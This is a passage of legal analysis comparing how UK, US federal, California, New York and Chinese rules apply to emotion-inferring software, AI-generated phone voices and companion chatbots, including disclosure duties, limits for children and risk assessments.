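In October 2022 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned organisations about software that analyses emotions, because it was worried about discrimination and doubted that the technology worked. It also said it had yet to see any emotion AI that complied with data protection law.

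The warning was blunt but did not create a ban. British law gives biometric data special protection only when an organisation uses it to identify someone. A system that infers a caller's mood without using her voice to identify her may therefore fall outside the strictest rules. The company still needs a lawful basis for analysing her voice, and must treat her fairly and explain what it does. If the system infers that she is depressed, the company is probably handling health data, which has its own special protection.

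The ICO's 2024 guidance on biometrics dealt mainly with recognising people. In its 2025 strategy on AI and biometrics, the regulator promised to set a high bar for software that infers emotions or intentions from people's bodies or behaviour. Neither document specifically bans emotion inference. Sentiment analysis remains common, judging by Pannini and Benassi's 2026 survey of British call-centre workers. Some of the software used may analyse only words, so the survey doesn't show that companies ignored the ICO's warning.

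### Artificial voices on American phones

The US rule on robocalls covers synthetic voices whether or not they are expressive. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Except in emergencies, a company generally needs a person's consent before using such a voice to call their mobile phone. People can sue for $500 per unlawful call, and courts can triple that for wilful violations.

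If YunYou Freight had called 11,000 American drivers on their mobiles without consent, it could have been liable for at least $5.5 million. The calls would have been unlawful whether they came from the plain chatbot or the one that said "um". With consent, both chatbots would have been allowed, and the 2024 ruling didn't require either to disclose that it was AI.

The rule doesn't protect the woman asking the pharmacy line about ibuprofen, because she made the call. Its application to outgoing calls has also been less certain since 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act. A company could now argue that a live conversation with an AI differs from the recorded messages Congress had in mind in 1991.

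### Companion chatbots in California and New York

California's first companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, covers AI systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). Because this definition depends on what a system can do, a general voice assistant might qualify even if its maker calls it a productivity tool. The law exempts bots used only for customer service, which leaves out a clinic's booking line and probably a pharmacy's.

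The law also exempts some smart speakers, but only those that don't sustain a relationship or produce outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". A speaker with an expressive voice could therefore lose its exemption. The law would still apply only if the speaker met the main definition, so reading the weather in a warm voice wouldn't make it a companion. This is still the clearest case in these laws where making a voice more moving could change a product's legal position.

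The operator has to tell adult users that the chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Someone who opens an app called ChatGPT presumably knows this already. New York's law is stricter and requires spoken or written notice at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

New York's definition is slightly narrower than California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that only New York's definition refers to a chatbot's ability to remember users and start conversations unprompted. A voice interface that sighs sympathetically but doesn't remember users or ask them personal questions would probably fall outside the New York law.

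People who are injured because an operator violates SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This right could be hard to use against an expressive voice, because the law does not limit how warm a voice can sound. A person would have to trace the injury to a violation, such as failure to give a required notice.

Senate Bill 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, restricts how companion chatbots behave with children under 18. The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming that it can feel emotion, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging breaks. The rule on breaks could cover the goodbye teaser that De Freitas and colleagues tested on adults.

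Under the law, a companion chatbot may be allowed to sound hurt when a child says goodbye, even if it couldn't say the same thing in words, because its tone doesn't *claim* that it has feelings. But operators must also prevent the chatbot from "expressing or simulating romantic interest", and a flirtatious tone could do that without any romantic words, so a reviewer who checked only transcripts would miss it.

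Unless a parent changes the settings, children can use a companion for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. The four-week ChatGPT trial can't be used to judge whether these limits are low enough, because nobody in it averaged as much as half an hour a day. Operators that don't determine users' ages must give everyone the protections meant for children, so some adults will get a more restrained companion.

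Operators must also assess risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion. Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), children who suffer actual harm, or parents acting for them, can sue. The same law deletes SB 243's protections for users known to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break, without giving a separate date for the deletion. If the deletion takes effect on the usual date of 1 January, children will seemingly have neither set of protections for six months.

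### China's rules on emotional interaction

China's internet regulator and four other agencies issued interim measures on humanlike AI on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. As Jiang reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (2026), they apply to public services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication styles to provide continuous emotional interaction. A voice companion can meet this definition without software that labels emotions. The December 2025 draft specifically included audio interaction, as Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) explains.

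The final scope is narrower than the draft's and excludes customer-service bots and productivity tools, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Even without that exclusion, a booking line that sounds worried for ten seconds would be hard to describe as continuous emotional interaction. A general assistant that people confide in every evening is harder to classify, because its maker may call it a productivity tool while its users treat it as a friend.

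According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial authorities before launch, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) adds that services may not generate content for minors that could trigger extreme emotional responses. A frightening or pleading voice might trigger such responses even when the words are fairly mild.

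Protecting users from emotional harm may require a system to monitor their emotions. The 2025 draft required providers to assess users' feelings and dependence, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. A voice companion might try to do this by inferring emotion from tone of voice, a kind of inference that European law restricts. It could then miss a desperate user who speaks calmly, or interrupt someone who is shouting only to be heard over traffic.

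董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the measures define their main concepts poorly and test for vulnerability too crudely. They propose also considering people's mental condition. This could protect a lonely adult whom an age limit misses, but somebody would have to judge that adult's condition, and the sound of a voice is weak evidence for it. 董 and 汪 also want separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which would help settle who is responsible when one company builds a companion on another's model.

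China's industry ministry has also proposed rules for humanoid robots. The draft would require reminders that the robot isn't human and a quick way to shut it off. Like the measures on emotional interaction, these requirements would apply whether or not the robot detects feelings, so they would cover a robot that sounds affectionate but doesn't analyse its owner's voice.
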